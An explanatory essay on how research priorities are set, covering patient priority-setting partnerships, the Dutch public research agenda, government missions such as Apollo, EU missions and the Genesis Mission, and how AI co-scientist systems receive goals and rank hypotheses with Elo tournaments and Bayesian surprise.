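Part of this gap may come from the choice of conditions. The partnerships covered problems such as tinnitus, pressure ulcers and cleft lip, where drugs are seldom the main treatment, while the trials could be about any disease. The knee study avoids this problem because it compared priorities and research within one condition. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* does the same for people on or near dialysis. It reports that about 20% of clinical research on these patients addressed their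 top ten priorities, and that four of the ten had received virtually no attention. The 20% figure isn't obviously too low, because a list of ten can't include everything worth studying.

Drugs were also twice as common in non-commercial trials as in the partnerships' priorities, which companies' interest in selling drugs doesn't explain. Crowe and colleagues suggest that drug trials are easier to design than trials of therapy or of the way a clinic works. They also think some questions never occur to researchers. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a British collaboration on lung research, said that without the asthma partnership nobody would have identified the enthusiasm for breathing exercises, which were then tested in a trial.

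How a funder invites proposals also seems to affect which trials it funds. Between 1980 and 2002, British funders that waited for researchers to propose trials paid mainly for drug trials, and mainly in cancer and heart disease. Government health programmes that chose topics before inviting proposals supported many more kinds of treatment.

### What funders paid for afterwards

Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance ... Priorities?*, matched 452 British studies, worth nearly £113 million, to the 23 questions that reached the partnership's final workshop. Studies that addressed the top priority, finding more effective and kinder treatments, received £94.2 million. Five questions received no funding. One of these, which children had ranked first, was how to make being in hospital a better experience (for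 example, food, internet, toys and visiting).

The audit covers grants from January 2020 onwards, but the partnership didn't agree its list of priorities until November 2022, so the audit shows how well funding matched the priorities, not whether the priorities changed it. The question about food had no funding, but children may need a hospital to spend money on better food more than they need a study of it. That reasoning doesn't apply to another question with no funding, about the long-term effects of the antibiotics, painkillers and laxatives that children take during cancer treatment.

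Palliative care provides a longer record. Bish and colleagues note that the charity Marie Curie repeated an earlier audit in 2023 and found that funders had put some money into the partnership's priorities. But the top priority, care outside working hours, ranked only ninth out of eleven for direct funding. The whole field received only £6.47 million in 2022, or 0.23% of British spending on health research, according to *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (2026).

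Clinicians who set priorities for themselves have had more success in getting them studied. In 2015 a research network for children's emergency medicine in Britain and Ireland drew up a list from its members' questions, without patients or families. Studies across several hospitals have since addressed most of those priorities, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026). The clinicians could do the research themselves. The vitiligo partnership had a similar advantage, since several of its organisers were researchers who could run a trial.

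A patient group without such allies may not get its priorities studied. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people who between them were familiar with 25 partnerships. The charity behind the partnership on chronic Lyme disease, whose origin and treatment doctors dispute, couldn't persuade any clinical researchers to join its steering group. Seven years later, no British study had addressed the partnership's priorities. Funders told the interviewers that a top ten was only one of many influences on their decisions, alongside their own mission, their budget and the opinions of their review panels.

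The NIHR has since opened a standing call for studies that address partnership priorities, and Fuse's *Funding opportunities* still listed it in July 2026. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)* shows that the call also covers the palliative care list, which Marie Curie updated in 2025. The call gives applicants more reason to address the priorities, but researchers still choose which ones to apply for, so questions that are unpopular with them could stay that way. The congenital heart group went further by setting up a network of hospitals to run the trials itself.

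### Who takes part

*Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care* (Jessa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 partnerships. A median of 312 people took part in the first survey and 22 in the final workshop. Only 14 partnerships reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the first survey.

When a workshop has so few participants, one or two can change the result. *Research priorities for children's cancer* (Aldiss, Hollis and colleagues, 2023) describes how two young adults argued for a question on chronic fatigue and pain after treatment, because these symptoms had greatly affected their lives. A vote moved the question from eleventh place to tenth. It displaced a question on emotional support that was among the children's top five, though participants thought a broader question already covered that topic.

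Organisers have tried hard to reach more people. Severe heart defects are about twice as common among South Asian and Black babies in Britain as among white babies, so Drury and colleagues translated their survey into four South Asian languages, distributed posters through mosques and appeared on a Muslim television channel. Nobody completed a translated version. Of the 387 patients and relatives who replied, 17 said they had Asian heritage and two said they were Black. Only approaching families at clinic appointments seemed to help.

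Separate processes have worked better for age groups that others might outvote. The heart partnership expected parents to dominate, so it produced separate lists for children and adults, and the adult list included pregnancy and heart failure. The drawback was that the move from child to adult care, which concerned both groups, made neither top ten. In the cancer partnership, eight children and teenagers held their own workshop, and the adults then moved most of the young people's choices up the final ranking.

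### Broad questions and missing causes

The cancer workshop partly resembled Kitcher's ideal. Most participants began with questions from their own experience, then changed their minds as they listened to one another and looked for questions that would help as many families as possible. They ranked a question about Hickman lines, the tubes used to give children drugs and draw their blood, lower because not every child has one.

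This was considerate, but it favoured questions too broad to study without more work. "Can we find effective and kinder treatments" could describe much of cancer research. When Bish and colleagues matched the 452 studies to the 23 questions, every study fitted at least one, so a funder could hardly use the full list to reject a study. The Hickman line question was among the five that got no money, although a research team could have started on it fairly directly.

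Somebody therefore has to turn each broad priority into a question that a study can answer. The vitiligo organisers did some of this early by rewriting submissions in standard forms, such as "How effective is treatment X when combined with treatment Y?" Another approach is to use the overlap between lists. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* (Crocker, Moore and colleagues, 2024) grouped the top-ten lists from many partnerships into shared themes, so that researchers could design studies relevant to several conditions.

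Critics also worry that patients will neglect basic research in favour of treatments. The partnerships suggest that organisers are often responsible for this neglect. More than half of the vitiligo submissions were about causes, prevention and the course of the disease, and the organisers removed them all. The organisers of the heart survey told people not to ask about causes but still received 129 such questions, mostly from parents. The children's cancer partnership allowed these questions, and the question of why children develop cancer came second in its final ranking. Studies addressing it received £16.6 million.

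Partnerships can't easily accommodate the kind of basic research that Vannevar Bush had in mind, which helps treat a disease nobody was thinking about. A person with vitiligo has no reason to ask for a study of bacteria that might one day lead to a treatment. Even if a partnership welcomed questions about causes, this research would need other funding.

### Twelve thousand questions from the Dutch public

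The Netherlands invited questions about all of science. Wim de Haas writes in *National Research Agendas* that the Ministry of Education had asked for a national research agenda to help steer science policy. In 2015, members of the public, researchers and businesses sent in about 11,700 questions, according to the government site Officiële Bekendmakingen. The consultancy Technopolis Group reports that one person asked, "Is the universe a computer?"

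Panels of experts checked the questions for validity and relevance, grouped them and wrote broader questions for each group. After three conferences on these broader questions, the organisers condensed them further, into a final 140. The coalition in charge included universities, research councils and the two largest employers' federations. Specialists therefore decided how the public's questions were turned into the final ones. In the British partnerships, patients also helped to merge the questions and make the final choice.

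| Exercise | Questions people sent in | After merging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitiligo | 1,427 | 93 | One top ten |
| Children's cancer | 1,299 | 108 | One top ten |
| Congenital heart disease | 1,060 | 108 | Two top tens |
| Dutch National Research Agenda | About 11,700 | 140 | 140 questions linked by 25 themes |

The Dutch agenda had an advantage over most partnerships because the government gave it a budget. The cabinet began with €32 million, according to Erasmus Magazine's *32 million for Dutch National Research Agenda*. NWO, the national research council, became responsible for carrying out the agenda in 2018, and the budget later reached €130 million a year, according to Research Professional News' *The Dutch Research Agenda incorporates thousands of questions submitted by the public*. But researchers had 140 broad questions to choose from and so kept a lot of freedom over what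 to propose, which makes the budget weak evidence of how far the public changed their work.

The Dutch exercise drew some of the same criticisms as the partnerships. Technopolis Group mentions concerns that the questions were biased, even though anyone could send one in. NWO (2016) warned that the agenda did not cover everything important, and wanted enough room left for curiosity-driven research outside it.

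All these exercises depended on people reading and merging many questions. The heart partnership's steering group spent many weeks on its 1,060 questions. A language model could produce a first grouping much faster, which might let a partnership accept more submissions or spend more time in clinics talking to families who never answer surveys. Checkers would need to review the questions the model had merged or thrown out as well as its summaries, because a rare question can be lost in a common one without making the summary look wrong. People make such mistakes too. When two of the researchers on the childhood cancer audit independently matched the same sample of studies to priorities, they agreed 88% of the time. A partnership could test software in a similar way and include patients among the checkers, since they are the most likely to notice when rewording has changed their question.

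## What happens when governments set the goals?

A government can pay people to pursue the goals it chooses, whereas a patients' workshop can only recommend its top ten. Under mission-oriented policy, a government organises public funding around a stated goal, such as landing people on the Moon, instead of dividing it among fields or individual proposals. A mission needs a goal, a deadline or test that shows whether anyone has reached it, a budget, and someone with the authority to stop projects that aren't helping.

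The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, shows why the authority to redirect research matters. Physicists at Los Alamos worked for more than a year on a bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In mid-1944 they found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in such a weapon. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, abandoned the design and within weeks reorganised the laboratory around a different one. A funder that had promised the first team a five-year grant couldn't easily have redirected the work that way.

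### The Moon and cancer

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him before the decade ended. Engineers already understood the physics. NASA, the American space agency, spent about a year comparing ways to make the trip and chose to send a small lander down from a craft in lunar orbit. At its peak the agency received more than 4% of federal spending. In July 1969 anyone with a television could see that it had succeeded.

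Ten years after Kennedy's speech, President Nixon called for the same kind of effort against cancer, and in December 1971 he signed the National Cancer Act. The National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in five years. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday, but biologists didn't yet know what makes a cell cancerous. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared the plan to aiming for the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. One large programme, already under way, looked for viruses that cause human cancers and found few, though its methods later helped scientists identify HIV. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, in large part because fewer people smoke.

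The war on cancer funded cell research generously, and that research produced much of the biology behind later treatments. But the government couldn't plan it the way NASA planned the moon landing, because nobody could work backwards from a cure to a list of tasks.

Apollo also had the advantage that NASA was its own customer, so the programme could succeed without anyone outside it having to change how they lived. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could reach the Moon couldn't fix its inner cities. Part of his answer was that people disagreed about what the problem was, which engineering couldn't settle. Missions seem to work best when people know roughly how to reach the goal, agree on what would count as reaching it, and put one organisation in charge of both doing the work and using the results.

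### Mazzucato's case and the European missions

The economist Mariana Mazzucato thinks governments should set missions even for problems that don't meet all these conditions. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argued that public money, much of it from defence agencies, had paid for the internet, satellite navigation and other technologies that private firms later profited from. She concluded that governments already influence the direction of innovation and should do it openly, for purposes the public cares about. Her 2018 report for the European Commission proposed that missions be bold, measurable and time-bound, and involve many disciplines and industries. The government would set the goal and let competing teams decide how to reach it. One example was a hundred carbon-neutral cities by 2030.

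The European Union launched five missions in 2021 as part of Horizon Europe, its research programme, and one of them had nearly that goal. EU legislation named the five areas. Boards of experts then helped turn them into specific goals, with some input from panels of citizens. According to the European Commission's *EU Missions two years on* (2023), the missions received €1.8 billion in their first years, or 10% of the part of Horizon Europe that pays for work on societal challenges and industry. The Brussels Times' *EU climate resilience targets surpassed as Horizon Missions eye 2030 ambitions* (2026) gives the Commission's latest figures:

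| Mission | Goal for 2030 | Progress by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate adaptation | Support at least 150 regions and communities in becoming resilient | 292 regional and local authorities had adopted measures |
| Cities | 100 climate-neutral and smart cities | 107 cities had signed climate contracts |
| Cancer | Improve the lives of more than 3 million people | Current work should reach 2.3 million by 2030 |
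| Oceans and waters | Protect and restore marine and freshwater ecosystems | 121 solutions tested at 349 sites |
| Soil | 100 "living labs", such as farms that test new methods | 45 established |

Most of these figures count activity rather than results. A region may still flood after adopting a flood plan, and a city that signs a contract has only promised to cut its emissions. In its 2025 evaluation of Horizon Europe, the European Commission reported that no city had been designated climate-neutral by November 2024. The cancer mission was still working out what "improving lives" means for a disease that can return after treatment, and the missions had no final monitoring framework, although the law required them to specify indicators. About 30% of the people and organisations consulted thought missions were more effective than ordinary collaborative research. On progress, 20% were satisfied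 and 12% were dissatisfied, so most had no strong view.

The 2023 assessment found little private investment, and many participants considered the missions' management "cumbersome, complex and lacking transparency". ERRIN (2026), a network of European regions, thought the Union had still only partly built the missions into its other policies and funds. The Commission nevertheless wants to keep the missions in the next research programme, for which it has proposed €175 billion over 2028–2034, according to the European Court of Auditors (2026).

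### What wartime research left behind

Five years is too short to judge whether a mission changes the direction of research, but the American effort in the Second World War can be studied over a longer period. Vannevar Bush, who later argued for letting scientists choose their own subjects, ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which spent about half a billion dollars on radar, penicillin, malaria drugs and much else.

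In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced what happened to the places and technologies that received wartime research money. They treated each technology in each county as a separate cluster and compared clusters by the share of their wartime patents that the office had funded. Clusters with more wartime support produced more patents until at least the 1970s, and their counties gained high-tech firms and jobs. American invention as a whole also made a lasting shift towards the technologies the office had backed.

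A government can redirect research for decades, but that doesn't show it chose a better direction than scientists would have. Some of the favoured counties may also have gained people and firms that would otherwise have prospered elsewhere. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against applying the wartime example too widely. They note that people who want to copy it usually cite the Manhattan Project, although the office ran dozens of other programmes. During the war, the armed forces could say what they needed and many scientists willingly dropped their own work to provide it, whereas in peacetime a government has to rely mostly on money.

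### How much it costs to move a scientist

Funding has only a weak effect on which topics scientists choose to study. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how American biomedical scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health invited proposals on particular topics. The invitations mostly attracted scientists already doing similar work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of similarity on a scientist's chance of applying was about 100 times as large for those in the top 1% of similarity as for those at the 80th percentile. Larger budgets also attracted more applicants, but their effect was much smaller than that of similarity.

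The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that getting a scientist to change topic slightly, by one standard deviation, took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The published abstract omits the figure but still describes the costs of switching as large. It adds that the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to more than repay the extra cost, a point in favour of such funding.

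Scientists may have good reasons to stay in their own fields besides career pressures. Hill, Yin and colleagues examined millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. A government that draws specialists into an unfamiliar field may therefore pay more for worse research, at least at first.

AI could make it easier for scientists to change fields. A liver specialist who moves into soil science has to learn a new literature and new methods, find equipment and win over reviewers who have never heard of them. An AI agent could shorten the reading and write much of the code, though it couldn't supply the equipment or a reputation in the field. In fields that need only computers, a funder might skip the specialist and assign agents to the new topic directly. This is an inference, because Myers's data come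 from before such agents existed. FQxI's *Risky Business* also describes some contrary evidence from James Evans and colleagues, whose research found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas.

If the inference is right, governments would gain more control over the agenda than they have had in peacetime. A minister with a foolish goal has always had to find scientists willing to work on it, and their reluctance has been a check on bad choices. That reluctance would matter much less if the ministry could buy computing time instead of hiring scientists. It could also abandon a mistaken goal more easily, because hundreds of people's careers wouldn't depend on continuing.

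### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program built around AI that aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy, which leads the mission, is a major funder of physics and runs 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle accelerators to nuclear weapons.

Trump's executive order gave the energy secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 challenges in areas that included nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The president's science adviser would then review the list and expand it with other agencies. The order didn't require anyone to consult the public. In early 2026 the Energy Department announced 26 challenges, which it had chosen for their potential to benefit Americans measurably and advance the mission's AI platform, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory. They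 include delivering fusion energy sooner, predicting water supplies and cleaning up nuclear waste.

Officials made the final choice, but many of the ideas came from scientists. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by a Washington think tank written before the first project awards, found that the department had drawn most of the 26 challenges from work already under way at its laboratories. It also pointed out that the executive order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, which had only one goal. A later call for proposals listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges. Some challenges have a clear test, such as building nuclear reactors twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half. Other challenges and the overall goal lack one, since there is no agreed way to measure the productivity of science.

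The Genesis Mission also reverses Mazzucato's advice to fix the goal and leave the method open. It starts with AI and applies it to a long list of goals. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* describes the government's priorities as "stress tests" for the platform. A programme that starts with AI could easily favour problems that suit AI over problems that matter more.

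*US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reported in July that several federal agencies were contributing to the mission. The first year's awards covered 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The October round included $159 million for larger, second-phase projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). By the autumn of 2026, most projects had been running for only a few months, too short a time to show whether AI was making the laboratories more productive.

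### Objections to missions

Whoever sets the goals can choose ones that serve their own interests. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, worries that political and industrial interests will capture the scientific agenda as AI takes over more of the work, and treats Genesis as the most ambitious example of that change. When IFP wrote, at least 24 organisations had signed agreements with the department, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. Members of the mission's consortium contribute computing power or expertise and receive access to government data and facilities. Companies that sell AI therefore have a stake in a programme based on the assumption that AI is the solution. IFP is more hopeful because it thinks public laboratories could learn a lot from richer private ones if the agreements are well written. It also warns that shortening the list of goals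 would anger the laboratories left out and the members of Congress who represent them, which may help explain why the list is so long.

Special interests can also capture research that has no government mission. Drug companies, for example, spend little on malaria. Defenders of missions can add that when a goal is public, voters at least know what they are paying for. This argument is strong for the reactor challenge, where anyone can later compare the costs, but weak for a promise to double productivity, because officials could choose the measure afterwards.

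Missions may also crowd out discoveries that nobody planned, which was part of Polanyi's objection to central direction. IFP gives the example of the Protein Data Bank, which began as a collection of protein structures at Brookhaven and which Google DeepMind used decades later to train AlphaFold. That collection would have been hard to justify as a step towards any goal on a list of national challenges.

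How serious this is depends on the size of the mission and the source of its money. The EU's missions took a tenth of one part of a research programme, so most of the programme was unaffected. According to IFP, most of the early Genesis money came from the department's regular budget, so other work could lose funding. The first $294 million for the challenges was less than 4% of the roughly $8 billion that the department's Office of Science spends each year, but the mission has grown since. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Budget figures for the programmes that could lose money would be better evidence than the reports or his denial.

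Finally, a mission can keep its goal after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply. The Commission's 2023 assessment found that the EU's missions left too little room to discuss progress at a high level and change direction. Some rigidity is useful, because people won't hurry to meet a deadline that officials can move, and suppliers won't invest in a goal that might be dropped after an election. Los Alamos kept its goal and changed the design, but that approach works only if the goal is still worth reaching.

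The order behind Genesis requires the energy secretary to review the challenges every year in light of progress, national needs and the administration's priorities. A yearly review is frequent for research that takes a decade. But the department hopes to cut the time to a solution from years to months. If it succeeds, some projects will finish before anyone reconsiders whether they are worth doing.

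## How do AI co-scientists receive goals and rank hypotheses?

A government mission or a patients' top ten supplies a goal, but somebody still has to turn it into hypotheses and decide which to test first. AI co-scientists now do part of that work. Google first described its Co-Scientist, one of the best documented, in February 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed account of the system, followed in May 2026.

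### From a request to a ranked list

Co-Scientist uses one language model, Google's Gemini, in several roles. Each role has its own instructions, and the developers call it an agent. The agents work at the same time and reuse one another's output, but a run goes roughly like this:

1. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language. The request can be a single sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached, and it can include limits, such as which experiments the laboratory is able to do.
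2. The software turns the request into a plan, which lists the user's preferences and constraints and the criteria for judging hypotheses.
3. A generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate among experts.
4. A reflection agent reviews them, much as a journal referee would. It discards obviously flawed ideas, compares the rest with published work, and checks the assumptions behind each one separately.
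5. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps to remove duplicates and to match close rivals.
6. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner each time. The strongest get a simulated debate of several rounds, and the others a single round.
7. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leaders. Its versions enter the tournament as new competitors, so a bad revision can't replace a good original.
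8. A meta-review agent summarises the faults that keep recurring and adds the summary to the other agents' instructions. At the end it writes an overview of the best ideas.

The scientist then reads the ranked list and chooses what to test. Scientists can also change the goal, criticise hypotheses or add their own earlier in the process. In a test on leukaemia drugs, the expert spent less than an hour writing the request and about three hours reviewing the results.

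By default, Co-Scientist's hypotheses should fit the goal and be plausible, novel, testable and safe. This list resembles Polanyi's tests of scientific merit, which included plausibility and originality, but it omits another of his tests, scientific value. The system relies on the user to judge whether the question is important, and the user can add other criteria.

The wording of the request therefore strongly affects which hypotheses rank highly. In the liver fibrosis test, the scientists asked about epigenetic changes, which affect how active genes are without altering the DNA sequence. A drug that worked in some other way had little chance of ranking highly, even if it might have helped many patients.

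### The arithmetic of the tournament

The ranking agent uses Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that hypothesis A will beat hypothesis B:

A's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

If A has a rating of 1200 and B has 1400, the exponent is 200 ÷ 400, or 0.5. Ten to the power of 0.5 is about 3.16, so A's chance is 1 ÷ 4.16, or 24%. After the match, each rating changes according to how unexpected the result was:

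new rating = old rating + K × (result − chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how much one match can change a rating. With K = 32, a common value in chess, an upset win by A adds 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, to A's rating and subtracts the same number from B's.

| Hypothesis | Rating before | Chance of winning | Rating if A wins | Rating if B wins |
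|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1200 | 24% | 1224 | 1192 |
| B | 1400 | 76% | 1376 | 1408 |

A gains three times as much from a win as it loses from a defeat, but it is expected to lose three times as often as it wins. If the ratings are accurate, the gains and losses cancel out on average. If A is better than its rating suggests, it will win more often than expected and its rating will rise.

This works well when a single quality, such as skill at chess, determines who wins. Hypotheses have several qualities, and they can beat one another in a circle. Suppose a judge prefers whichever of two hypotheses is better on at least two of three criteria:

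| Hypothesis | Novelty | Plausibility | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Y | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Z | Worst | Best | Middle |

Suppose hypothesis X beats Y on novelty and plausibility, Y beats Z on novelty and testability, and Z beats X on plausibility and testability. No order of the three is right, but the Elo formula will still produce one, which will depend on which matches took place and when. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo ratings have limitations but consider them a good proxy for relative ranking.

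An Elo rating also measures a hypothesis only against the others in its tournament. If every idea about fibrosis is poor, the least poor will still rise well above 1200. A funder can't use ratings to choose between a fibrosis drug rated 1500 and a migraine drug rated 1600 in another tournament, because the two were never compared and the ratings don't measure how much a hypothesis matters or which disease deserves the money.

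### Do the ratings measure quality?

Google ran the system on 203 research goals and found that the ranking agent rated hypotheses from later in a run higher than earlier ones. The later hypotheses could have been better, or the other agents could have learned to match the ranking agent's preferences, since all the agents use the same underlying model and the meta-review agent passes on lessons from the ranking agent's debates.

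For 15 of these goals, the biomedical researchers who set them also supplied their own best guesses. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually received higher ratings than the guesses, but the ratings again came from its own tournament. In a separate comparison with other AI models, all four language models used as judges preferred Co-Scientist's output. Two of the judges came from OpenAI, so a possible Gemini bias toward its own output can't fully explain the result, though language models might share preferences that scientists don't.

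The test with human judges was less impressive. For 11 of the goals, experts ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which system had produced it. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would have given each system an average of about 2.5. The experts rated its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

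In tests of individual agents, the reflection agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one, which is much closer to what they deserved. It had more trouble telling correct answers from wrong ones. On a set of difficult science questions, it had about a 63% chance of scoring a correct solution above an incorrect one, compared with 50% for guessing. These tests used Gemini 2.0, and newer models would probably do better.

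The system relies on open-access papers, and scientists seldom publish failures. A better model wouldn't fix these gaps in what the system can read. If laboratories have tried an idea and abandoned it without publishing the result, the idea will look both plausible and novel.

### What happened in the laboratory

The leukaemia test began with 2,300 approved drugs. Co-Scientist ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, and oncologists saw the top 30. They chose five to test, favouring drugs that act on several processes involved in relapse and treatment resistance. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish.

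One of those, binimetinib, worked at very low doses in most of the cell lines. But doctors had already tried it in patients with advanced leukaemia, with limited benefit, so the proposal was a new way to use the drug, not a new connection between the drug and the disease. The developers therefore asked for candidates that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in a laboratory. Experts again picked three from the list, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

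The table shows the dose of KIRA6, in nanomoles per litre, that cut cell survival by half. A lower number means the drug is more potent against those cells.

| Cells | Dose |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (comparison cells without the leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the comparison cells, which suggests that KIRA6 might kill some leukaemias at a dose that spares other cells. But the comparison cells were more sensitive to the drug than two of the four leukaemia lines were. KIRA6 is a reasonable lead for one kind of leukaemia, though most such leads fail long before they reach patients.

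Experts also helped select the fibrosis drugs that outperformed Gary Peltz's choices. They took forward three of the system's top-ranked targets. These experiments therefore tested the software and the experts together. Measuring how much the ranking contributed would require testing low-ranked hypotheses too, or having the same experts choose from an unranked list.

### A question the laboratory had already answered

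José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa of Imperial College London study fragments of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Some of these fragments, called cf-PICIs, build their own protein shells but need a tail from a virus to get into a new cell. A viral tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria, yet the same fragments turn up in many species. After years of work, the team found that the shells leave the cell without tails and attach to tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different bacteria.

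The team had not yet published the result when Google offered them Co-Scientist. They gave it a question they had already answered, because a new hypothesis might have taken years to check, as Levey explains in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five hypotheses, and the first matched the team's discovery. According to Google DeepMind, Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

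The system had a good deal of help. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the researchers gave it their question, an introduction and a list of references. The researchers already knew that the fragments depended on viral tails, and the title of a 2023 paper from the group described the fragments as stealing those tails. The system still had to work out that the tails could come from viruses that infect many different bacteria. The introduction and reference list also narrow the search, especially when their writers know the answer. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, who works on language processing, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, and called the study "more of a showcase paper".

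Still, when the team gave the same material to seven other AI tools, none proposed the last step, according to *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a thinkmicrobe blog post by a microbial ecologist. Those tools answered in minutes while Co-Scientist ran for days, so extra computing may explain part of the difference. The blogger also thought the five hypotheses, as reported, read more like research directions than claims an experiment could refute.

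The lower-ranked ideas may be better evidence of the system's usefulness than the top-ranked hypothesis, which matched what the team already knew. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research. Penadés said that his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it, so the system affected what a laboratory studies.

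Dias da Costa hoped that AI could direct scientists to the most important questions. This experiment couldn't show that AI can do this, because the team had chosen the question more than ten years earlier.

### Systems that choose more for themselves

Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, appeared in Nature on the same day as Co-Scientist. Robin's developers chose the disease it would work on, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Nature Asia reports that Robin proposed a process in retinal cells to target and drugs that nobody had suggested for the condition. According to Clinical Laboratory International, two of its agents search the literature and a third analyses laboratory results and proposes follow-up experiments. People ran the experiments, but Robin chose which process to target. In the fibrosis test, people made the equivalent choice when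 they decided that the answer should be epigenetic.

AutoDiscovery, from the Seattle non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), can start without a research question. The user supplies a dataset, and the system proposes hypotheses about it, writes code to test them, and uses the results to choose what to investigate next. It favours results that would most change its expectations, and the size of that change is called Bayesian surprise.

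An improbable event isn't always surprising in this sense. Any particular pattern of static on a television screen is extremely improbable, but seeing it doesn't change what a viewer believes about anything. Bayesian surprise measures the change in belief. If a model gives a hypothesis a probability p before seeing the evidence and q afterwards, a simple version of the formula is:

surprise = q × log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

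| Probability before | Probability after | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.65 |

The first result confirms the model's initial estimate and scores very little. The other two reverse that estimate and score about thirty times as much, whether the hypothesis turned out to be true or false. AutoDiscovery estimates the probabilities by asking a language model many times, with and without the evidence, whether the hypothesis is true and counting how often it answers yes. Its actual formula also allows for uncertainty about those probabilities. Because the surprise can be calculated only after the analysis, the system extends lines of inquiry that have produced surprises so far and occasionally tries neglected ones.

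It makes sense to look for surprise, since an experiment that can't change anyone's mind is usually a waste of money. But this formula measures a language model's surprise, which can come from gaps in the model's knowledge or errors in the data. If a clerk had entered missing ages as zero, the system might find a surprising but false link between infancy and melanoma. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and colleagues reported that people with expertise in the subject also found about two-thirds of the system's discoveries surprising. But Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) says that in work with cancer researchers, some of the system's statistically surprising hypotheses made little biological or clinical sense until the researchers contributed their own knowledge. Even a real surprise can be trivial, such as an unexpected number of white pebbles on a beach.

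The AI Scientist comes closest to automating a whole project, though only in machine learning, where the experiments run on computers. Researchers at the company Sakana AI and several universities described it in Nature in March 2026. The system starts with a broad topic or some code, proposes ideas, checks whether they are new, runs experiments and writes a paper. An automated reviewer then scores the paper by the standards of a machine-learning conference. In one version, the model also rates its own ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility.

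In the best-known test, the developers gave the system the theme of a conference workshop, chose three of the papers it produced and submitted them with the organisers' permission. Human reviewers gave one paper scores high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. That is an achievement, but the reviewers were judging whether the paper met one workshop's standard, and a paper can do that while addressing a question that few people need answered.

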